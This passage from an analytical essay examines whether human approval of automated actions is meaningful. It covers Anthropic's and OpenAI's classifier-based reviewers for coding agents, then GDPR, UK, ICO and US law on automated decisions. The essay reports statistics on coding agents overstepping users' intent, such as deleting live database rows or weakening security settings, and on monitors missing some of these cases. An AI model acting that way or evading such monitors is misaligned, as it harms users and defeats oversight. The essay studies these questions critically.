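At the end of the study, Anthropic warns that a rule requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends that regulators ask instead whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

The advice against mandating approval clicks is sound, since a required click does not ensure that the user is paying attention. But evidence that approval declines over time does not show that monitoring works better. Someone whose agent has been running for forty minutes behind another window is "in a position to" intervene because they can press the stop button, but they may not notice when they need to.

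On 9 March 2026 Anthropic (2026) repeated the argument in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for comments on the security of AI agents. After summarising the February data, the company wrote: "Oversight has not decreased, it has moved." The study had concluded more cautiously that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". This passage of the submission also omits the caveat about default settings.

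Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic gives per-action approval more credit, calling it "an important backstop". It warns that this check will weaken as agents take hundreds of actions per session, and wants to keep it while adding others, such as showing users a plan before work starts and flagging actions that are hard to reverse. The company also argues that if every action needs approval, "the person might as well do the task directly".

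Anthropic sells coding agents, and a duty to approve each action would make them less attractive, so it had a commercial reason to conclude that users no longer needed the approval prompts. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because Anthropic holds the logs. Neither fact makes the data wrong, and the company published most of the caveats itself and urged NIST to encourage other developers to release comparable figures. A regulator should still notice that the evidence and the recommendation came from the same company within three weeks of each other.

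### A second model takes over

By the end of March, Anthropic had introduced an optional auto mode. In this mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without any check, since programmers can review those edits later. Most other actions, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. After a block, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return control to the user.

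In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It missed nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to.

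Hughes wrote that whether 17 percent is acceptable depends on the comparison. He considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. He recommended it to the first group, and to careful users for tasks where the extra safety wasn't worth the effort.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for individual subscribers and small teams. The change took effect a week later (Hall 2026, *PSA*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons. Users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts but rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell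 commands in advance, and many of these rules would approve any script in a common programming language.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, because agents that run for hours without stopping use more of the models it sells. In the announcement, Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The keenest programmers may have adopted it first, so the setting may not have caused the whole difference.

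### The planted command

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from the kind of experiment needed to show tested capability. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

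The testers rejected 143 commands, or 13.6 percent of the total, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the full set. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers rejected six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. On these figures, a habituated human stops almost no commands that the software would have allowed.

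Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like habituation, and it fits the fall in refusals that Vance and colleagues measured over three weeks. But some of the drop could reflect differences between people, because testers who click quickly see more prompts. Unless the vendor chose at random when to plant the command, the experiment can't separate habituation from those differences.

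The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, so mistakes had no real consequences for them. A programmer who could wipe out a week of her own work might read more carefully. But 17 percent is still a poor catch rate for a command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, and real stakes would have to raise it several times over to match the classifier's. A high catch rate alone doesn't show that a classifier works well, since one that blocked everything would score 100 percent. The low rate of wrongful blocks in March mostly resolves that concern, although those figures came from the company's staff.

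Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and the customers had agreed to the use of their data. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The result agrees with the experiment but is not enough evidence on its own, because users chose their own mode and may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing.

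### The average user as the benchmark

Anthropic says it spent months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In March, an Anthropic engineer had also compared the classifier with a careful reviewer and said it might be a step back. By August, the comparison no longer included a careful reviewer, although Anthropic still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

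Anthropic therefore tested what the classifier could do but set the pass mark by how people behaved in practice, so the test gets easier to pass as users become more careless. A classifier that stopped only 20 percent of the dangerous commands would also have beaten the testers, and 6 percent would have been enough to beat people who had already seen 50 prompts.

The main argument for the change is that the classifier did far better than it needed to in this case. A user whose database survives because of the classifier benefits regardless of why she stopped reading prompts. Few users reviewed prompts carefully, and many had turned them off, which was worse than approving them carelessly. Insisting on careful review would have left those users with no check.

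The objection is that Anthropic's own product helped to create the average user's approval habits by asking too often and about the wrong things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything in advance.

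Anthropic's figures for plans support the same conclusion. Users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of prompts, so they are still able to say no. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because users reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, and most individual commands are harmless. Still, designers chose to make plans short and readable and to show them before the work starts.

The vendor did not run the comparison that would test this objection. It could have shown some testers only the commands that the classifier had flagged, with a plain description of what each would do. If the testers caught most of the dangerous ones, the problem would be too many prompts, and the remedy would be fewer and better ones. They might still miss them, since experiments on vigilance suggest that people are also bad at watching for rare events. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier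 is better than the old prompts, but not that people cannot catch dangerous commands.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they decide on an agent's requests. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue. They also cite Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions with little transparency or control. Users who choose automation under those conditions do not necessarily endorse it.

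In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, the consultant Vonk (2026) writes that he had switched to auto mode in June, before it became the default, and accepted responsibility for any mishap. He was less comfortable with making it the default, because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Users can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and those who had already set a different default kept it.

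### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had reached a similar design by April for its rival agent, Codex, which works inside a sandbox and needs permission to act outside it. The company's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional mode in which a separate agent decides on these requests. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four denials, so only three cases reach the user, who would otherwise have faced 720 prompts.

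Trębacz and colleagues argue that "approval friction harms security", and give reasons similar to Anthropic's. Frustrated users remove the sandbox, write rules that allow every command beginning with "python", or approve what they don't understand. Both companies therefore present reducing human approval as a way to improve safety.

OpenAI uses past approvals differently, however. To check that auto-review would not get in the way, the researchers tested it on requests that staff had approved in March, and it accepted 99.1 percent. If staff had approved some of these carelessly, auto-review would score better for repeating the mistake. The researchers tested safety on constructed cases instead, in which an agent tried, for example, to delete something irreversibly or weaken security settings without permission. Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of these. Staff habits therefore influenced the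 test of convenience but not the standard for safety. This is better than judging the software's safety against the decisions of distracted people, although OpenAI did not test how people would have done on the same cases.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that everyday actions should be frictionless and riskier ones "should stop for review". When auto-review is on, another agent usually does the review.

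### Where the attention goes

Users who no longer approve an agent's actions might still oversee it by reviewing its finished code, judging its plans or setting limits in advance. The claim that oversight has moved to these tasks depends on whether users do them well.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review finished code in public software projects where agents submit pull requests and a person decides whether to accept them. The study covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups according to the reviewer's experience at the time. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the least experienced group to 42.4 percent in the most experienced, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. These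 figures give more weight to people who reviewed more often. When every reviewer counts equally, the approval rate rises less, from 30.5 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6 percent in the second.

Either growing inattention or better code would produce this pattern. Yu and colleagues think inattention is more likely, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They reason that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as on how closely the reviewer looks, so someone who reads every line of a good pull request may have nothing to write.

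Some of Yu and colleagues' other checks are more useful. The pull requests did not get smaller. Approvals of human programmers' work in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did. This is evidence against the agents having improved generally, since new versions reach novice and veteran reviewers alike. But experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well and assigned it those. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure code quality. To separate earned trust from inattention, someone would have to count the defects that reviewers missed, or plant defects and count how many they caught.

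Even careful code review can miss harmful actions by a coding agent. An agent that reads a password file or deletes a backup may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code later cannot replace checking the action before approving it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, and people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true share could be higher. Respondents who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

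Claude Code offers a planning mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole approach before work begins. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this as shifting the user's review from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgment. The high rejection rate for plans supports that description. A trial that Anthropic published in October, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, is less encouraging. Fifty professional analysts worked through a data set with a coding agent and then recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's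 arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial does not show how many bad plans people would catch. But the result weakens the assumption that people who delegate the small steps still make the large decisions themselves.

Setting limits in advance is also difficult. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. When overreach did occur, a person had usually approved it explicitly at the time. Participants were poor at both foreseeing and recognising overreach, but worse at foreseeing it.

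This matters most for beginners. The submission to NIST described new users as reviewing each action while they build trust, and experienced users as having learned when to step in. The August default starts beginners where experienced users had ended up, without the sessions in between. It is uncertain whether approving a few hundred commands teaches anyone to supervise an agent, since people give them so little attention. But the February data came from users who had started with the prompts on, so it cannot show how people who never see the prompts will supervise.

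### Beyond programming

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the individual and team plans, starting the following week. The company says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but notes that the data in the August announcement apply only to Claude Code.

That difference matters, Anthropic had written in its February study, because software is unusually easy to supervise: people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the move from approval to monitoring might be slower or take another form. The study's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. A classifier may well catch mistakes in actions like that better than a tired user would, but the published experiment tested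 only commands in a coding session.

By early December the default had also spread further within programming. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, lists auto mode as the starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code for the terminal and a popular code editor, no longer limited to certain plans. It says the classifier "reviews actions instead of you", and recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users now have to recognise that their work is sensitive and change the setting before they begin.

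## Credit scores and job applications: when a human decision counts as automated

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can oversee a system effectively. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, how a particular decision is treated depends on whether a person took a real part in it. Lenders and employers have had to make that assessment for years, and courts and regulators have begun to review it.

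### One word in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which normally include letting the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

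Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software refuses a loan on its own, the bank needs one of the three justifications and must be ready to explain the logic. If software recommends refusal and a clerk clicks "refuse", Article 22 doesn't apply, provided the click counts as human involvement. The bank still has its other GDPR duties, such as keeping data accurate, but it has avoided the strictest ones with very little effort.

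Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap early. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law, cites their guidelines, last revised in 2018. The guidelines require a person's involvement to be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The test now usually called *meaningful human involvement* comes from these guidelines.

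### SCHUFA: a score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

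OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. She appealed, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The judges held in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it was, at least where the score plays a determining role in granting credit. They went through three conditions:

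- There must be a *decision*. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability.
- The decision must rest *solely* on automated processing. The score did, because SCHUFA's software calculated it without human help.
- The decision must have *legal or similarly significant effects*. It did, because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

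The judges also worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have decided anything. She could not get one from the bank either, because a bank generally does not know how the score works.

The CJEU treated the credit score as a decision in its own right, and as "solely" automated because nobody took part in calculating it. The banks' conduct mattered because it showed how much the score affected people. The court did not examine what a loan officer does with an application, or for how long, and it did not find that anyone at the bank had rubber-stamped the score. Its approach made the loan officer's diligence largely irrelevant to SCHUFA's position, since a careful officer could help SCHUFA only by refusing fewer of the people with low scores.

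The score therefore counted as a decision because of a factual finding (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Suppose a company sells the same score to two banks, one of which refuses nearly everyone below a threshold while the other treats the score as one item among many. Article 22 may cover only the score sent to the first bank, even though the company did the same thing both times. Its legal duties depend on the habits of customers it doesn't control and may not be able to observe.

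SCHUFA accurately described who made the decision under the contracts, but the judges gave more weight to evidence of what lenders did. The lenders' habit made the law stricter, because the more routinely banks refused people with low scores, the stronger the case for regulating the score. The invented benefits office, by contrast, hoped that a common habit would excuse it. Other authorities have since applied Article 22 to scoring. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores.

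### Uber's two-person review

The SCHUFA judgment left open how the law treats an organisation that puts a person between the software and the outcome and says that this person decides. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with that situation eight months earlier, in three linked judgments against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes the process as Uber presented it. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and alerted a specialist risk team. Two members of the team made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software reported. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* notes that both had to agree before Uber closed an account. On paper, this was a better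 review than most organisations offer.

In 2021 the district court accepted the team's work as "meaningful human intervention". EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that it did so because Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation. The court therefore never had to find out whether the team worked as described.

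On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. It held that the human reviews had not been shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after an initial block and then based its decision on the conversation. The fourth driver lost because nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account.

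The two courts considered the same written procedure and reached opposite results, mainly because the appeal court expected evidence that staff had followed it. The appeal court did not accept a stated procedure as sufficient proof. It is less clear that it judged what reviewers did in practice, since it had no review times or approval rates to inspect. Uber lost because it showed too little of what its reviewers did. Some of them may have worked carefully without leaving evidence of it, a problem a company can easily fix by keeping records.

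The interview is an imperfect sign of real involvement, because a member of the risk team could phone a driver, read out the software's findings and close the account as planned. But an interview can provide information that rechecking the same data would not, since the driver may know why a journey looked fraudulent.

The classification also determined what the drivers could find out. The appeal court held that the right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision and an algorithm has played a crucial supporting role. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for such an explanation in 2020. On the Dutch court's view, an organisation that adds a genuine reviewer owes less explanation, even if the reviewer relies heavily on a score that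 neither can explain. Even after winning, the drivers did not get their information quickly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records that a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and when it suspended or removed them for low ratings. Uber has appealed, and said in a Reuters report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated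 suspensions and deactivations* that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can be expensive, but it doesn't help distinguish real review from token review, because the authority found no review at all.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let them do this even where a human could have made the decision.

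### The United Kingdom puts the test into statute

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Article 22 with new provisions. Under these, a decision is "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The legislation now includes the test that European authorities had developed in guidance.

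The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the old article largely prohibited automated decisions, but since 5 February 2026 organisations may make them if they provide safeguards and a right of challenge. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The information regulator, the ICO, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An employer whose human review fails the test has not necessarily made a prohibited decision, but it must inform candidates about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and give them a way to contest the result.

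The ICO published its interpretation on 31 March 2026 as draft guidance. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the human involved in a decision should:

- assess and review it at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
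- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

An organisation could use a job description and a course certificate to show that its staff have authority and training, but it would have to observe their work to show that they assess each case and consider the data. The five factors require both kinds of evidence, but they do not require evidence that reviewers can catch errors. A reviewer who considers every file and misses most of the errors could therefore satisfy all five.

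Under the draft, reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision about a person. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, since designers work long before there is a candidate or customer to consider. Organisations should also keep a record of how the human was involved, which Uber lacked in Amsterdam.

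The ICO's draft is vaguer about how much consideration is enough. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a human resources manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but it assumes that the manager did review the data. If she had approved 980 of the last 1,000 warnings within four seconds of opening each one, the draft contains no figure for judging whether that was enough. The omission is defensible, because a manager could easily evade a fixed minimum time by leaving the file open, but much will then depend on how investigators interpret a log.

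The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The final version does not seem to have come out by early December. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" as a next step. In *New ICO guidance on ADM*, Slaughter and May expects the positions in the draft to feed into a statutory code of practice, which would in effect ratify them.

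### What employers thought their tools were doing

On the same day as the draft, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, the results of an inquiry into hiring. Over 30 employers described their use of automated tools between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that the tools only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO concluded that many were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions.

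The typical tool gives each candidate a "fit" score based on a written application, a skills test or answers to interview questions. Employers argued to the regulator that people made the decisions, because hiring managers had to look at the scores on a dashboard and select by hand the candidates who would go through. But *Meaningful human involvement*, the chapter on this question in the ICO's report, reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

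In a case study in that chapter, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can also read everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats her rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

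So the same manager, using the same screen on the same afternoon, can make human decisions about some candidates and automated ones about others. The average review time would hide this. If she spends ten minutes on each of 100 green candidates and three seconds on each of 900 red ones, her average is just over a minute, which might look like a quick but real review. An inspector would need to examine the rejections separately, because the people the decision hurt are the ones who got almost no attention.

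Employers have a strong reason to work this way. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Spending five minutes on each would take about 830 hours, or nearly 21 weeks for one person working full time. At four seconds each, it would take 11 hours. A company buys the tool to save that time, and the ICO acknowledges that such tools exist to reduce human labour. It found that the tension between efficiency and real human involvement was most noticeable when employers were rejecting applicants.

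Some automatic filters fall outside the rules on automated decisions. Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The ICO does not regard the outcome as a decision, because the system only applies a fixed rule that a person chose and does not evaluate the candidate. An employer could try to exploit this by presenting a judgment as a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone who scores below 60. But calculating the score still involves evaluating the candidate, so the threshold should not take the rejection outside the rules.

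Employers who mistakenly thought that people were making the decisions had therefore not told candidates about automated decisions or set up the required safeguards, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. The makers of the tools may share some of the responsibility. The regulator had previously found that many of them did not design or market their scores for making decisions, but employers were using the scores that way regardless.

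The inquiry is limited as evidence because the employers volunteered, and the regulator did not audit or investigate them. It examined their processes but not what happened to candidates, and it did not say how many employers' decisions it considered automated. The volunteers may be more confident about their compliance than other employers, in which case compliance elsewhere could be worse, but they may also be unusually interested in automation. The ICO cites a separate survey of 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals, in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations it believed were automating hiring decisions, and that they committed to improving their practices.

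A survey of businesses gives a more reassuring impression. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely costs and benefits, cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these organisations, 84 percent said they checked the system's outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking, and only 2 percent reported no oversight.

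These figures do not contradict the hiring inquiry. The survey covers all kinds of AI, much of which makes no decisions about people. A company could also truthfully say "We check outputs" if it checked one in fifty, or if it read only the candidates rated green and ignored those rated red. Under the draft guidance, either company would still be making solely automated decisions about everyone it left out. The answers are also self-reports, which the inquiry found to be unreliable.

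The ICO makes a similar mistake in the assessment itself. Only 1 percent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decision-making is rare because "many systems retain a level of human involvement". But the label shows only that the organisations believe a person is involved. If the hiring inquiry is any guide, some of them are wrong and the true figure is higher than 1 percent, though a survey of this kind cannot establish how much higher.

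### New York and California

New York City's law on hiring tools gives an employer's own account much more weight. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain tools for bias each year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's score or recommendation alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

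An employer can therefore conclude that the law does not apply because its managers treat the score as one factor among several and give it no special weight. The definition does refer to how the score is used, and it would probably cover the British manager who rejects red candidates at a glance, because she considers only the score. But the employer makes that assessment itself, in private, and has no duty to publish it, and candidates cannot see how much weight a manager gave the score.

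The effect was visible within months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers might have been breaking the law, using no such tool, or using one in a way they considered exempt. The title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer is complying.

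The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls. Better enforcement would have caught more missing documents, but it could not have shown which employers without them were exempt unless the department inspected how their managers used the scores.

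California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in a way that is harder to satisfy just by describing a human role. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about loans and jobs. They exempt a decision only if a person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations took effect in January 2026 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements on automated decisions, which include advance notice and, in many cases, a right to opt out.

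California's requirement to review and analyse is the important difference from New York's test. The manager who glances at a red score has the authority to change the outcome and probably knows what red means, but she has analysed nothing. A business that relies on her would be using automated technology, whatever its manual requires. The Californian test is close to the British draft, which also expressly rules out spot checks and calls for records. Businesses in California still make the first assessment themselves, so the definition will have the same weakness as New York's if nobody asks to see the evidence.

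### When the reviewer agrees because the tool is right

In both Amsterdam and the British hiring inquiry, the written procedures were respectable, but looking at what reviewers did showed that their review had no substance. The same approach could wrongly fault people who are doing their job well, because a good tool is usually right and a careful reviewer will usually agree with it.

As with the caseworker's 980 approvals, the count alone isn't enough to tell who is careful. Suppose two loan officers each refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low credit scores, but only one of them reads the files. For both officers, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", the finding that mattered in SCHUFA. Under the British draft, only the officer who reads the files is meaningfully involved.

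This is because the SCHUFA test depends on how far the score determines the outcome, while the British test depends on whether the reviewer considered the case. The SCHUFA test makes sense for a credit agency, which should not escape its duties because a bank employs conscientious staff. OQ needed to know how SCHUFA had scored her, however carefully someone read her application. But it would be a mistake to apply the phrase "almost all cases" as a test for the loan officer, because a high rate of agreement can show that a score matters to applicants without showing that anyone was careless.

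Agreement is not even a reliable measure of the score's influence. The bank could measure that influence by hiding the score from its officers in a random sample of cases and seeing how often they refuse. If they still refuse 97 percent of the low-scoring applicants, the score changes very few decisions, because the other information in the file leads to the same result. If they refuse only 60 percent, the score accounts for most of the 38-point difference. Anthropic used a similar method when it used a coin flip to choose which option a coding agent recommended to analysts.

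Even a large influence would not prove that the officers were inattentive. An officer who changes her mind because a well-tested score contains information she lacked has used it as intended. Only planting wrong scores would show whether the officers' reliance was justified, and none of the European, British or Californian tests requires this. These tests protect a person's claim to have someone consider their case, while other rules are meant to make the outcome accurate.

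A careful reviewer can defend herself against a suspicious approval rate if the system records more than her clicks, such as whether she opened the candidate's answers, consulted a document the tool had not seen, or asked for more information. These records are better evidence than a written reason for each decision, because writing reasons can become automatic, as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators, who wrote down numbers without noticing them. They would also remove any incentive to reverse decisions for show. A regulator who looked only at approval rates would encourage employers to advance a few red candidates at random, which would improve the statistics without giving any application a fair reading.

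Some reviewers will fail the test for understandable reasons. A manager who has read 200 applications the tool marked red and found nobody worth interviewing has learned that its red ratings are usually right, and it is reasonable for her to read the next one more quickly. The ICO would still treat a rejection at a glance as automated, however accurate the tool. That seems right, because the 201st candidate is entitled to know either way whether a person rejected them or they were rejected on the score alone.

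The harm done by misclassifying a decision as automated or human depends on the legal consequences. In the United Kingdom, an employer wrongly treated as automating its decisions has to inform candidates and give them a way to respond. A candidate whose automated rejection is wrongly treated as human may get neither. The second mistake seems worse, so it is reasonable for the British regulator to demand strong proof of human involvement. Under the EU's Article 22, the employer would also need one of the three justifications, and might have to stop using the tool. A European court therefore has more reason to hesitate before calling a reviewer's work symbolic only because a log shows fast reviews.

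Even if the company accepts that a decision is automated, rejected candidates can ask for a person to intervene, and that person may be as inclined to agree with the score as the manager was. But only some of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants for those 100 roles would ask, so the company would have time to read their applications properly. Applicants would first have to know that software had rejected them, and most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too general to make this clear.

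## Health insurance: doctors who sign off denials in seconds

British job applicants can ask for a person to step in after software has rejected them, but American health insurers usually need a professional's decision before they refuse to pay. Insurers can reject claims for care that was not *medically necessary*, meaning roughly that the patient's condition did not call for it. According to the news organisation ProPublica, many states require an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it for this reason. California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to deny a claim for this reason.

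Insurers also make this promise in their contracts. Members suing Cigna cite policies under which a "Medical Director" determines medical necessity, and UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. This wording specifies who decides but little about how, so a doctor who signs a denial without reading anything about the patient has arguably complied. Cigna's lawyers have argued something close to that.

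### Fifty denials in ten seconds

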